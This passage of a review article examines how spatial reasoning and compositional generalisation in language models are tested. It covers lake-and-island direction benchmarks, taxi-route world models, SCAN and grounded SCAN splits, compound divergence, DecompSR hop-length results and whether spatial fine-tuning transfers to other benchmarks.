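With 16 lake examples in the prompt, accuracy on the other five templates fell from 7.35% to 3.75%. The lake rule is right for three of those five, so a model that applied it consistently would have scored 60%. Andreakis and colleagues describe the rule as wrong for all five and blame it for the drop, but a score of 3.75% suggests that the model had not picked up the rule at all. With 400 lake examples, the model scored 12.79%, and 3,380 of its 4,800 answers were "south". Always giving the same answer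 scores 12.5%, so the rise from 3.75% is hardly evidence of learning.

These results come from a very small model, and the fine-tuned versions were trained five times on each of thousands of questions. The results don't show that putting examples in the prompt would fail with a larger model.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model on StepGame, using only its one-hop and two-hop questions with compass directions. Accuracy on the cardinal-directions benchmark then reached 14.43% at best, when the training penalised errors only in the answer. When the training also penalised errors in predicting the question text, accuracy was 9.01%, partly because the model tended to produce chatty text instead of a direction. Training on a table of combined compass relations (if x is south of y, and y is east of z, where is x from z?) gave 7.22% at best.

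Training on StepGame therefore raised the model's accuracy from well below the guess rate to slightly above it. Some of that gain may come from learning to reply with a single direction. StepGame has no shores and nothing with an inside or an outside, so it is not very surprising that the training didn't help with the distinction between lake and island.

### The Minimum Viable Dataset

Andreakis and colleagues then set out to build the smallest kind of training set that would solve the benchmark, which they call the Minimum Viable Dataset. They drew four requirements from the eleven experiments:

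- It should include every direction that the model will need.
- It should include conflicting cases, like the lake and the island, so that no single rule fits everything.
- It should show each component, such as following a shore or turning round, on its own.
- It needs little variety in words that don't affect the answer.

The researchers began with 16 settings, such as a blue square, an oasis and the coast of America, and generated 15,360 questions. They avoided the benchmark's own verbs and persons. In one question, Jeff is sauntering south along the east border of San Marino, and the model has to say where San Marino is. Whenever the trained model failed on part of the benchmark, they added material to the training set.

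| Training set | Score on the benchmark | What still failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lake and island rules in new settings | 81.16% | Some questions outside the plain lake and island templates |
| Plus varied phrases for turning round | 83.3% | Every park question |
| Plus varied park questions | 99.91% | Five road questions, all with "unicycling" |
| Plus varied phrases for the course of a road | 100% | Nothing |

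(The 83.3% follows from scores of 100% on five templates and 0% on the sixth.)

The final 100% is not a held-out result, because the researchers looked at which test templates the model got wrong and added training questions to fix those errors until it got every template right. Some of the added questions are also close to the test wording. One is the road template with most of the words replaced. It has Linda gliding along the north side of a path that "trends from east to west" and asks for the direction of the path. Close rewordings like this count as contamination in the sense used here, although the test questions themselves were not in the training set.

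The score shows that the model can handle unfamiliar verbs, persons and places in these six kinds of question, which may be enough for a developer whose device will only ever receive such questions. It does not show how the model would do on a seventh template, such as one about a walker on a river bank or outside a city wall. Andreakis and colleagues compare the model's 100% with o1's 92%, but o1 was not fine-tuned for the test.

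The intermediate scores are more useful for judging generalisation. After the second step, the model had trained on neither roads nor parks, and it scored 100% on the road template and 0% on the park template. In experiment 2, it had scored at least 93.6% on the park template after training only on lakes, so the larger and more varied training set made it much worse on that template.

Andreakis and colleagues attribute the failure to the complicated park sentence, which mentions the middle of a side and a bandstand in the centre. But a score of zero again suggests that the model consistently applied a wrong rule. In most of the published sample questions for the lake rule, the model has to locate the thing whose border the walker is following, such as San Marino, while for the island rule it has to locate something else, such as Italy. A model could learn to choose the rule by checking whether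 the two names match. Because the bandstand is not the park, a model using this shortcut would choose the island rule and get every park question wrong. Each wrong answer would then repeat the side given in the question, so checking the wrong answers could confirm or rule out this explanation.

### How far the results extend

Training on the final set also brought three other small models to 100%. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters started at 21.88%, and two sizes of Qwen 3.5 started at 13.00% and 17.92%. But these models did not go through the eleven experiments, so the 0% on islands and the two road scores come from one model, with a single training run for each split. Another run could easily change a figure like the 75% on the island with a turn, but chance is much less likely to explain a score of zero on all 1,920 island questions.

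Andreakis and colleagues conclude that small text-only models match sentence patterns and have no internal map of space. They leave the question open for large models. Their experiments give good evidence of pattern matching, since small changes in the training templates produced very different results on the same questions. The lack of an internal map is harder to establish from answers alone, because a model might represent the situation correctly and still apply the wrong rule. The researchers did not examine what happens inside the models.

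### Taxi routes with detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models from scratch on routes through Manhattan. Each training sequence gives a starting point and a destination, then a list of moves such as north or south-east. The models never saw a map. The researchers could check every move against the street network, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

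The researchers made three training sets. One contained the shortest route between each pair of points. A second contained routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, as they might be in traffic. The third contained random walks through the streets. No pair of starting point and destination appeared in both training and test.

On new pairs, all three models produced valid routes at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest. This test is like the random split in the first experiment by Andreakis and colleagues, because the pairs are new but the models saw the same kind of route in training.

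The researchers then introduced detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal move, and the model had to continue from there. They always left a route to the destination. The streets had not changed, so a program with a correct map that kept track of its position would have scored 100% throughout.

| Training routes | Number of routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
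|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest with varied street lengths | 31 million | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A detour probability of 1% sounds harmless, but it applies at every move. The shortest-path training set contains 120 million symbols in 2.9 million routes, or about 41 per route. Leaving out the starting point, the destination and the end marker gives about 38 moves. The chance that a route of this length has no detour is:

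0.99^38 = 68%

In a harsher version of the test, each replacement was the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability. The shortest-path model then produced valid routes 66% of the time, which is close to the expected share of routes with no detour. By this rough estimate, almost any single forced move was enough to make a route invalid.

Although the random-walk model had the most training data, the variety of its routes seems to have mattered more than their number. The model in the second row was the same size, about 1.5 billion parameters, and was trained on more than ten times as many routes as the much smaller shortest-path model, yet it did no better with detours. Random walks are full of moves away from the destination, so a detour was much less unusual for the model trained on them. As with the road template, the test resembled one training set much more than another.

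### Failure despite a good map

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models had not recovered the street map. The map they reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same models and reached a different conclusion about the random-walk model. At 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. When they changed the position encoded inside the model, its next move usually suited the new position, so the model was using this information. In the shortest-path model, they could identify the position this accurately at only 12.7% of intersections.

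The two models thus fail on detours for different reasons. The shortest-path model represents its position poorly. The random-walk model has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position, especially when it has already made many moves and the destination is still far away, which was rare in its training data. Beckmann and colleagues ran their own version of the detour test, using the least likely legal moves. The random-walk model succeeded on 63.1% of routes and the shortest-path model on none. When they continually strengthened the random-walk model's internal signal for the correct position, its success rate rose to 71.9%. This supports their explanation, although most of the failures remained.

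Better training reduces the problem. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models on the random walks for six passes instead of one. With random detours at 75% of moves, an ordinary model produced valid routes 85% of the time. A model that also learned to predict its own next internal state reached 95%, as did one that learned to predict several moves ahead. These figures are not directly comparable with the original study's 74%, because that study took its test pairs of starting point and destination from a random split of the same data, while Teoh, Tomar and colleagues used pairs unlike those in training. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also reports that predicting several moves ahead made a model more robust to detours at 1% of moves on the shortest-path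 data, where even rare detours had been very damaging.

A held-out test can show that a skill is unreliable without showing why, and the remedy depends on the cause. A model that lacks an internal map needs training data from which it can learn one, while a model that loses track of its position needs practice with long and unusual routes.

A model can also predict well without having learned a general rule. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that accurately predicted the paths of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law of gravitation would have worked for both tasks, but the model's predicted forces followed a nonsensical law that changed with the sample of solar systems.

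## How can new combinations be tested apart from longer problems and unfamiliar words?

A clean test of new combinations uses the same words in training and testing, about equally often and in problems of the same length, and changes only which words occur together. Few benchmarks meet all these conditions, so when a model fails on a "compositional" question, the cause may be the new combination, a longer problem, or a word the model doesn't know.

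### Four facets of compositionality

*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) divides compositionality into facets that researchers can test one at a time. Four of them are common in spatial tests.

| Facet | What it means | Spatial example |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Combining known parts in new ways | After learning from "the cup is above the box" and "the key is left of the box", the model handles "the cup is left of the box". |
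| Productivity | Handling problems longer than those in training | After training on stories of up to five hops, the model answers questions with ten. |
| Substitutivity | Giving the same answer when a synonym replaces a word | The answer stays the same when "to the left of" becomes "on the left side of". |
| Overgeneralisation | Applying a general rule even to its exceptions | In the training answers, "left of" means left except in sentences about a mirror, but the model answers "left" for the mirror too. |

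Hupkes and colleagues count overgeneralisation, or applying a rule to its exceptions, in a model's favour. A child who says "goed" has never heard the word from adults, so the child must have applied a rule. Similarly, a model that gives the regular answer even where its training data contain an exception has probably learned the rule.

Success on one facet doesn't guarantee success on another. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) points out that a network can be productive without being systematic.

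### Withheld combinations in SCAN, grounded SCAN and CLEVR

The best-known early test is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. A network reads a command such as "jump around right" and has to produce the actions, in this case turning right and then jumping, four times. The language has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced Grounded SCAN, which adds a grid with coloured shapes, so that the correct actions also depend on where things are.

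| Test | What the researchers withheld | Ordinary test | Withheld cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | Every longer command with "jump" | 99.8% | 1.2% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | Every longer command with "turn left" | 99.8% | 90.3% |
| Grounded SCAN, direction | Every target to the south-west | 97.69% | 0% |
| Grounded SCAN, colour and shape | Every red square as a target | 97.69% | 23.51% |

(The SCAN scores are those of the best network in each experiment.)

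In the "jump" test, the training set included "jump" only on its own, but included "walk", "run" and "look" in all kinds of longer commands. The network did far better when "turn left" was the command that appeared only on its own. Lake and Baroni attribute this difference to the answers in the training set. The action of turning left occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", but the action of jumping occurs only in the answer to "jump".

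The "jump" test comes close to testing an unfamiliar word, because nothing in training shows that "jump" behaves like "walk". When Lake and Baroni added longer "jump" commands to the training set, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3% with eight added and 88.4% with 32. A system that had learned both the rule and that "jump" is a verb would not have needed so many examples.

A later SCAN test is better at isolating a new combination. *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021) describes a training set that contains both "around" and "right" but never in the same phrase, and a test set that contains all the commands combining them. The network has therefore trained on each word, but not on the two together. *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) reports that several specialised methods had already solved this test and the "jump" test, although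 both tests remained hard for conventional networks.

In grounded SCAN, the network scored 0% on targets to the south-west after training on targets in every other direction, including south and west. In 63.10% of the test cases, it ended up in the correct row or column, and its attention was on the correct cell. It usually walked all the way west or all the way south and then failed to make the last turn. The problem was producing the route, which requires a pattern of turns that the network never generated.

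These failures were specific to particular networks. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, found that a general-purpose Transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, did well on most of the grounded SCAN tests once it could relate the words to the grid more directly.

*CLEVR* (2016) applies the same idea to pictures of cubes, cylinders and spheres. *On transfer learning using a MAC model variant* (2018) describes its compositional test, CoGenT. In the training pictures, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In the test pictures, the two shapes swap colours. A model in *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018) scored 97.35% with the training colours and 83.50% after the swap. But spheres can be any colour in both sets, so some test questions involve no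 new combination. The drop on questions with new combinations may therefore be larger than the overall drop of about 14 points.

### Measuring how new the combinations are

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) turned this approach into a formula. It calls the parts of an example "atoms" and their combinations "compounds". A good split has nearly the same atoms in training and test, in nearly the same proportions, but very different compounds.

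In a small example grid, each cell stands for a drawing prompt, such as "draw a cup above a box", and every prompt has the same length.

| | above | below | left of | right of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | test | train | train | train |
| Key | train | test | train | train |
| Lamp | train | train | test | train |
| Shoe | train | train | train | test |

In training, each object appears with three relations, and each relation with three objects. The model then has to put a cup above the box, a combination it has not seen.

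To compare the two sets, let p be the share of an item in training and q its share in the test. The similarity of the sets is the following sum over all items:

C(α) = Σ p^α × q^(1−α)

It is 1 when the shares are identical and 0 when the sets have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues define two divergences from it:

Atom divergence = 1 − C(0.5), calculated on the parts

Compound divergence = 1 − C(0.1), calculated on the combinations

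The grid's eight atoms are its four objects and four relations. Each makes up one eighth of the atoms in each set, so C(0.5) is 1 and the atom divergence is 0. No combination appears in both sets, so C(0.1) is 0 and the compound divergence is 1, the highest possible value.

The small exponent of 0.1 makes the measure sensitive to leaks. Suppose that 1% of the training prompts come by mistake from the four test cells, spread evenly. Each of these cells then has a share of 0.0025 in training and 0.25 in the test:

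C(0.1) = 4 × 0.0025^0.1 × 0.25^0.9 = 0.63

The compound divergence falls from 1 to 0.37, whereas with an exponent of 0.5 it would fall only to 0.9. The larger drop is sensible because a model may learn a combination from a few examples, so whether the combination occurs in training at all matters more than how often.

Suppose someone withholds the whole "cup" row instead. The compound divergence is still 1, because no test combination appears in training. But the word "cup" doesn't appear in training either, so the atom divergence rises to 0.5, far above the limit of 0.02 that Keysers and colleagues set. The test now measures what the model does with an unfamiliar word. Andreakis and colleagues made this kind of split when they withheld "north-east" and "south-west" in their experiments.

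In questions about letters, as in StepGame, the names of the objects don't affect the answer, so a test built from a grid of objects and relations would be too easy. A better test uses a grid with relations on both axes and withholds a pair, such as "above" followed by "left of". It must also withhold the reverse order, because one step up and one step left lead to the same place in either order. The same applies to rewordings of the pair that state a relation from the other side, such as "B is below A" for "A is above B".

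Keysers and colleagues calculated the divergences from the rules that generate each example, weighting combinations to avoid counting overlapping ones twice. They tested three types of network on SCAN and on a new set of 239,357 questions, mostly about films, which the networks had to translate into database queries. On random splits, all three scored at least 97%. On splits with the highest compound divergence, they scored between 14.9% and 18.9% on the film questions and between 1.1% and 6.1% on SCAN.

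Across many splits of the film questions, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length for only 11% to 22%. New combinations therefore seem to have been the main difficulty. But the splits did not fully separate new combinations from length, because longer examples contain more combinations. In the splits with the highest divergence, the training outputs were on average only 73% to 84% as long as the test outputs. A small grid avoids this problem because every prompt has the same length.

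### DecompSR

Most users of current language models don't train them, so a benchmark for these models has to vary the questions instead of the training set. *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) changes one factor at a time: the number of hops, the names, the language, the order of the sentences or the presence of irrelevant sentences.

The generator creates a random walk on a grid that never visits the same point twice. It turns each step into a sentence using one of about 20 templates for that direction, and the question is about the two ends of the walk. A ten-hop question therefore needs all ten sentences, unlike many ten-hop questions in StepGame. A logic program with a list of the templates solved every story it was given, so the answer key follows from the generator's rules.

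The test of systematicity replaces the direction words with invented ones, such as "voure" for right and "eliam" for above. The prompt contains five solved stories, each in both the invented language and English, but no dictionary. The model has to work out what the invented words mean by comparing the versions.

| Hops | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, invented words | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, invented words |
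|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The guess rate is 0.125. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini works through a problem at length before it answers, while GPT-4o replied in about six tokens (words or pieces of words), too few for written working.

McPheat and colleagues conclude that the models lack systematicity, but the models' main difficulty was probably learning the invented words, because much of the drop in score from English already appears at one hop, where there is nothing to chain. o4-mini's score roughly halved between one hop and ten, both in English and with the invented words. If the invented words had also made chaining harder, its score should have fallen faster with them than in English.

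The prompt also has mistakes in three of its 25 sentence pairs, where the invented sentence doesn't match the English one. For instance, "voure" means right in several pairs, but in another the English sentence gives the six o'clock position, which is below. A model that compares the sentences carefully will find these contradictions, so the scores with invented words probably understate what the models could do with a correct prompt.

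GPT-4o and o4-mini each scored about the same whether the objects were named with codes, people's names, city names or invented names, which is good evidence of substitutivity for words that don't affect the answer. Changing the language had mixed effects. On one-hop questions, GPT-4o scored 0.96 in Hindi and 0.82 in Swedish, while o4-mini scored 0.95 in Hindi but only 0.30 in Swedish. Since GPT-4o answered most of the same Swedish questions correctly, faulty translations can't explain most of o4-mini's errors. o4-mini is also unlikely to be worse at Swedish than at a language it had only just been shown, so a problem with the format of its answers seems more likely.

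Another control is to replace ordinary language with structured text. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) compares results in eight languages with results on a structured-text version of the same tasks. If a model does well on the structured version and badly in one language, the language is the likely cause of the poor results.

### Does failure on long chains show that the rule is missing?

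In DecompSR's test of productivity, every model became less accurate as the number of hops rose. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed accurate over the most hops, but their accuracy dropped sharply at 50 hops and was close to the guess rate at 100. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle more hops. McPheat and colleagues interpret the decline as evidence that the models don't achieve significant productivity.

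A decline alone doesn't show that a model lacks the rule for combining steps. Suppose that it knows the rule and carries out each hop correctly 99% of the time. If a single slip ruins the answer, its accuracy after k hops is 0.99^k:

0.99^50 = 61%

0.99^100 = 37%

A person who knows how to add would also make more mistakes adding a hundred numbers by hand than adding two.

One task in DecompSR shows this effect without any chaining. McPheat and colleagues had models only translate the sentences and left the reasoning to a logic program, as Yang and colleagues had done with StepGame. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash on this task with o4-mini answering the questions itself.

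| Hops | 99% per hop | Gemini 2.5 Flash, translation only | o4-mini, sentences in order | o4-mini, sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had nothing to combine, but its accuracy still halved by 100 hops. Occasional errors are enough to explain the decline, since an accuracy of 99.3% per hop would give almost exactly its scores of 0.70 at 50 hops and 0.50 at 100.

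With the sentences in order, o4-mini also scored about as well at 50 and 100 hops as the 99% calculation predicts. When the same kind of story was shuffled, its score at 50 hops fell from 0.69 to 0.16. The rule for adding steps doesn't depend on sentence order, so a model that can apply it over 50 ordered sentences can still apply it when they are shuffled. But the shuffled version also requires finding the next relevant sentence at each step, and o4-mini seems to have failed at that.

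DecompSR asks only for the overall direction, so misreading one step out of 100 will often leave the answer unchanged. Small slips should therefore lower the score less than the 0.99^k calculation suggests, and they can't explain a score of 0.07. o4-mini also wrote less per hop on longer English stories. It averaged 2,277 tokens at ten hops, 3,418 at 50 and 3,068 at 100, a fall from 228 tokens per hop to 31. It probably stopped working through the longest stories step by step.

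McPheat and colleagues use the shuffled stories to test for overgeneralisation, which they, unlike Hupkes and colleagues, treat as a fault. They suggest that a model has picked up a strategy that only works on ordered stories if it fails on a shuffled story after seeing ordered solved examples in the prompt. In their results, o4-mini didn't show this pattern, since it scored higher on shuffled ten-hop stories after ordered examples (0.65) than after shuffled ones (0.52).

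When a model can't go beyond its training, its accuracy can drop abruptly as problems get longer. Ruis and colleagues trained a network on grounded SCAN commands that needed up to 15 actions. It scored 94.98% on new commands within that range, 19.32% on those that needed 16 actions and 1.71% on those that needed 17. A constant rate of slips would produce a gradual decline, so this collapse suggests a strategy tied to length. Part of the problem can still be as simple as stopping too early. When Lake and Baroni prevented their best network from doing so on a similar test in SCAN, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

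### The drop from one hop to two

Many models lost more accuracy going from one hop to two than at any later increase in length. GPT-4o fell from 0.99 to 0.60, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 fell from 0.99 to 0.67. This looks like better evidence of a missing rule than a drop on longer problems would be, because errors have little chance to build up over two hops.

But DecompSR, like StepGame, gives every step the same length, though directions in ordinary English don't imply this. The rule isn't in the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the solved examples. In one question that DeepSeek R1 got wrong, the first object is directly below the second, and a third object is up and slightly to the right of the first. The model has to give the third object's position relative to the second. The answer key gives "right". DeepSeek R1 answered "upper-right", which is correct if the upward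 step to the third object is the longer one.

The share of such questions can be worked out. There are eight directions for the first step and seven for the second, because the walk can't go straight back, which makes 56 pairs. The answer depends on the distances whenever the steps pull in opposite directions, either horizontally or vertically. If the first step is straight, such as right, this is true of two of the seven second steps. If it is diagonal, it is true of four:

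(4 × 2 + 4 × 4) / 56 = 24/56 = 43%

If all directions are equally likely, a model that combines relations correctly but assumes nothing about distance can be certain of only 57% of the two-hop answers. GPT-4o's score of 0.60 is suspiciously close to this, so the ambiguity about distance may have caused its errors. Stating in the prompt that all steps have the same length would show whether it did.

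The ambiguity may also explain some odd results for o1, which scored 0.04 at ten hops, well below the guess rate. It often replied that the story didn't contain enough information. McPheat and colleagues mark this as wrong because their logic program always finds a single answer, but the program's rules assume that all steps are the same length.

In tests with images, adding hops does not always lower accuracy. *MultihopSpatial*, a 2026 benchmark, has image questions with one to three hops. On this benchmark, the best 3-billion-parameter model in *Spatial Query Execution as Verifiable Rewards for Multi-step Spatial Reasoning* (2026) fell from 49.4% accuracy at one hop to 30.8% at three. In *SpatialChain* (2026), however, models were on average 1.9 points more accurate on multi-hop questions than on single-hop ones, which suggests that they struggled mainly with seeing each relation in the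 image.

### When is a combination new to a model trained on the web?

Lake and Baroni knew every command their networks had seen. Even the developers of a commercial language model would find it hard to search trillions of words of training data for every rewording of a combination. "Above" and "left of" surely occur together somewhere on the web. SCAN has been public since 2017, so a current model may have been trained on its withheld commands and their answers.

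Hupkes and colleagues describe the same difficulty for any model that learns from natural text. A success may come from memory or a shortcut, while a failure may only mean that the text could be learned largely without the rule. They therefore trained their networks on an artificial language.

Invented words are a partial solution. They make it almost certain that the test sentences are new, and anyone can generate fresh ones if the old ones leak. But once a model has inferred that "voure" means right and "eliam" means above, it can translate the story and use what it has already learned about those relations, and their combination may be very familiar. To make the combination new, a test would need invented relations with their own rules.

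Training a model from scratch lets researchers control exactly what is new to it. They can train it on every combination of objects and relations except those they choose to withhold, then compare its performance on the two sets. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison, using a score based on training accuracy and the gap between training and test accuracy, so that a model that never learned the task doesn't look compositional merely because the gap is small. The disadvantage is that models trained from scratch for these tests tend to be small. A small network's failure to combine "around" and "right" is weak evidence about a large model trained on much of the web, as later progress on SCAN and grounded SCAN showed.

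Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations. An and colleagues gave stories of three to ten relations to two families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained linear probes on the activations. A linear probe is a simple formula used to predict a quantity from the activations, here the position of one object relative to another.

| Model (English stories) | Correct answers | Variation in position that the probe explained |
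|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49% | 37% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4% | 38% |

The probe could read positions about equally well in both models, although Llama answered only 4% of the questions correctly. The models had to choose an option with a single token, and a score this low suggests that Llama probably had trouble with that format. Its answers alone would suggest that it had no spatial information.

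In both models the information was clearest in the later middle layers. In Qwen it then faded towards the final layers, which produce the answer. An and colleagues also found that altering the activations could change the models' behaviour, so the information had some causal role. They conclude that the models form spatial representations but make little use of them when answering.

The probes leave more than 60% of the variation unexplained, and they may overstate how much the models had combined the steps in a story. A relative position is a sum of steps, so a probe could predict part of it from traces of the individual direction words, even if the model had never added them up. The test stories also came from the same generator as the probe's training stories. A stricter experiment would train the probe on stories that never pair two particular relations, such as "above" and "left of",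 and check whether it can still predict the position when the two occur together.

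## Do gains from spatial training carry over to other tests?

Gains from spatial training usually carry over to other tests only in part. Held-out templates and combinations still come from the generator that produced the training questions, so a benchmark built by someone else is a harder test. For example, training on StepGame hardly helped a small model on questions about lakes and islands. In most of the studies below, a model that improved on the benchmark it trained for also improved somewhat on others, but some scores fell. Several of these changes seem to have more to do with how the model answers than with how well it reasons about space.

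### Results from five benchmarks

Five benchmarks come with their own training data, and their designers also tested the trained models on other tests. *SpatialChain* has yes-or-no questions about photographs, with written reasoning for the model to imitate. In *m2sv* (Shin, Buriek and Molybog, 2026), the model gets a map of a road junction and a street photo taken there, and must work out which way the camera was facing. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) has questions about cluttered real-world photographs. *Spatial-DISE* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles such as folding a flat pattern into a cube. In *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026), the model is shown a room and must answer questions about spatial relations after a change it doesn't see, such as moving an object.

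All results in the table come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. The m2sv model also had a round of reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and a program rewards the good ones.

| Training data | Model | Own test (%) | Outside tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialChain | Qwen3-VL-4B | 78.4 → 82.2 | ERQA 45.3 → 38.0; EmbSpatial-Bench 79.1 → 75.7 |
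| m2sv | Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.3 → 43.9 | MMMU 55.6 → 56.3; MMStar 60.4 → 64.4; MindCube between −1.9 and +16.4 points, depending on the format |
| SpatiaLab | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.6 → 36.6 | SPACE 23.4 → 28.7; OmniSpatial 40.3 → 47.4; Mind the Gap 35.9 → 47.6 |
| Spatial-DISE | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.1 → 47.0 | CV-Bench 75.9 → 77.4; SAT 65.3 → 69.3; SPACE 28.7 → 32.2; OmniSpatial 21.8 → 34.0; VSI-Bench (multiple choice) 19.3 → 22.6 |
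| SpaceCast-Bench | Qwen3-VL-4B | 34.0 → 65.7 | Average of six tests 33.5 → 38.1 |

Spatial training usually raises scores much less on outside tests than on a benchmark's own test. On SpaceCast-Bench, the model gained 31.7 points on the benchmark's own test and an average of 4.6 points on six outside tests, with a slight loss on one of the six.

Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. On OmniSpatial, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 40.3% in Wasi and colleagues' study, while the untrained 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored only 21.8% in Huang and colleagues' study. After training, the larger model still scored lower than the untrained smaller one. The multiple-choice scores on VSI-Bench, 19.3% and 22.6%, are below the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

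SpatiaLab's own test has the same problem. The untrained model scored 25.63% on the 60% of questions set aside for testing, but 41.43% on the full benchmark in the main evaluation. The choice of questions could explain this gap by itself only if the model scored about 65% on the other 40%. More likely, the two evaluations differed in their prompts or scoring. Because the starting score was so low, part of the gain after training may come from the model learning to answer in the form the scoring program expects.

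### A gain from saying "yes" more often

The scores for the two possible answers show that there may have been hardly any new skill to transfer in SpatialChain, although the result looks like a clear case of failed transfer.

| Questions in SpatialChain's test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer "yes" (566 questions) | 77.74% | 91.34% |
| Correct answer "no" (329 questions) | 79.64% | 66.57% |
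| All 895 | 78.44% | 82.23% |
| Average of the first two rows | 78.7% | 79.0% |

The model got 77 more of the "yes" questions right and 43 more of the "no" questions wrong. If both answers had been equally common, its score would have risen by only 0.3 points. The training set has 16,516 questions with the answer "yes" and 9,926 with "no", which could have biased the model towards "yes". A larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, improved by about 4 points on the same balanced measure, but the scores on outside tests are for the smaller model.

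This still doesn't explain why the smaller model got worse on ERQA, a test of reasoning for robotics, and on EmbSpatial-Bench, which asks about relations such as left, above and far. *SpatialChain* attributes the declines to the style of the answers. After fine-tuning, every output began with "Looking at...", whereas none had before, and the reasoning on ERQA shrank to 15% of its former length. Most of the drop on ERQA occurred within the first 63 training steps, or roughly 1,000 examples. That is enough training for a model to pick up a style, though it seems early for it to forget much about space.

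On EmbSpatial-Bench, accuracy fell more for "far" (from 64.0% to 56.6%) than for "left" (from 94.3% to 92.5%). About 63% of the training questions are mainly about left and right, and few are about depth. The model may still be able to judge depth but use an unsuitable style of reasoning, as *SpatialChain* suggests. Or it may have become worse at judging depth because it was trained mostly on other things. Fine-tuning the model on the same questions with reasoning in its original style would help distinguish these explanations. If the ERQA score then did not fall, the borrowed style would be the likely cause.

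### The same questions in another format

MindCube tests whether a model can form a picture of a scene from a few views. Shin and colleagues tried several answer formats on it, two of which used the same input.

| Format on MindCube | Untrained | After supervised training on m2sv | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 24.6% | 37.6% | 41.0% |
| Reason first, then answer | 46.9% | 40.3% | 46.1% |

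Training on m2sv seems to have made the model better at answering MindCube questions without written reasoning, but there is no sign that it could solve more of them than before. Its score on direct answers rose by 16.4 points. However, the untrained model already scored 46.9% when it reasoned first, which is more than the trained model scored in either format. Testing only direct answers would show the gain but miss this comparison.

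Shin and colleagues also report that models trained on MindCube score near random on m2sv, and they call the transfer asymmetric. But Qwen3-VL-8B scores only 34.3% on m2sv without training, and random guessing scores 31.4%. A near-random score therefore shows that MindCube training didn't help, but the score had little room to fall.

SpatiaLab allows an even closer comparison because each question comes in two versions, one with four options and one without any. Another model judged the free-form answers. After supervised training on about 560 multiple-choice questions, the model's score rose by 10.97 points with options and 1.07 without. On questions about size and scale, it rose by 17.11 points with options and fell by 3.95 without. Both versions used the same photographs and spatial relations, so most of the improvement must depend on having options to choose from.

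Wasi and colleagues conclude that this kind of training often teaches to the test. The model's gains of 5.24 to 11.70 points on SPACE, OmniSpatial and Mind the Gap may therefore overstate how much its spatial reasoning improved. OmniSpatial, for example, consists of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, so a model could score higher just by getting better at choosing options.

### Similar tests and varied training

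Huang and colleagues sort their puzzles into four groups, by whether they involve one object or several and whether anything has to move. When they trained a model on one group at a time, it improved mainly on that group. Training on puzzles with several objects and movement raised the score on static single-object puzzles by 3.9 points, but training on the static single-object puzzles considerably lowered the score on puzzles with several objects and movement. Training on all four groups together raised the score in each.

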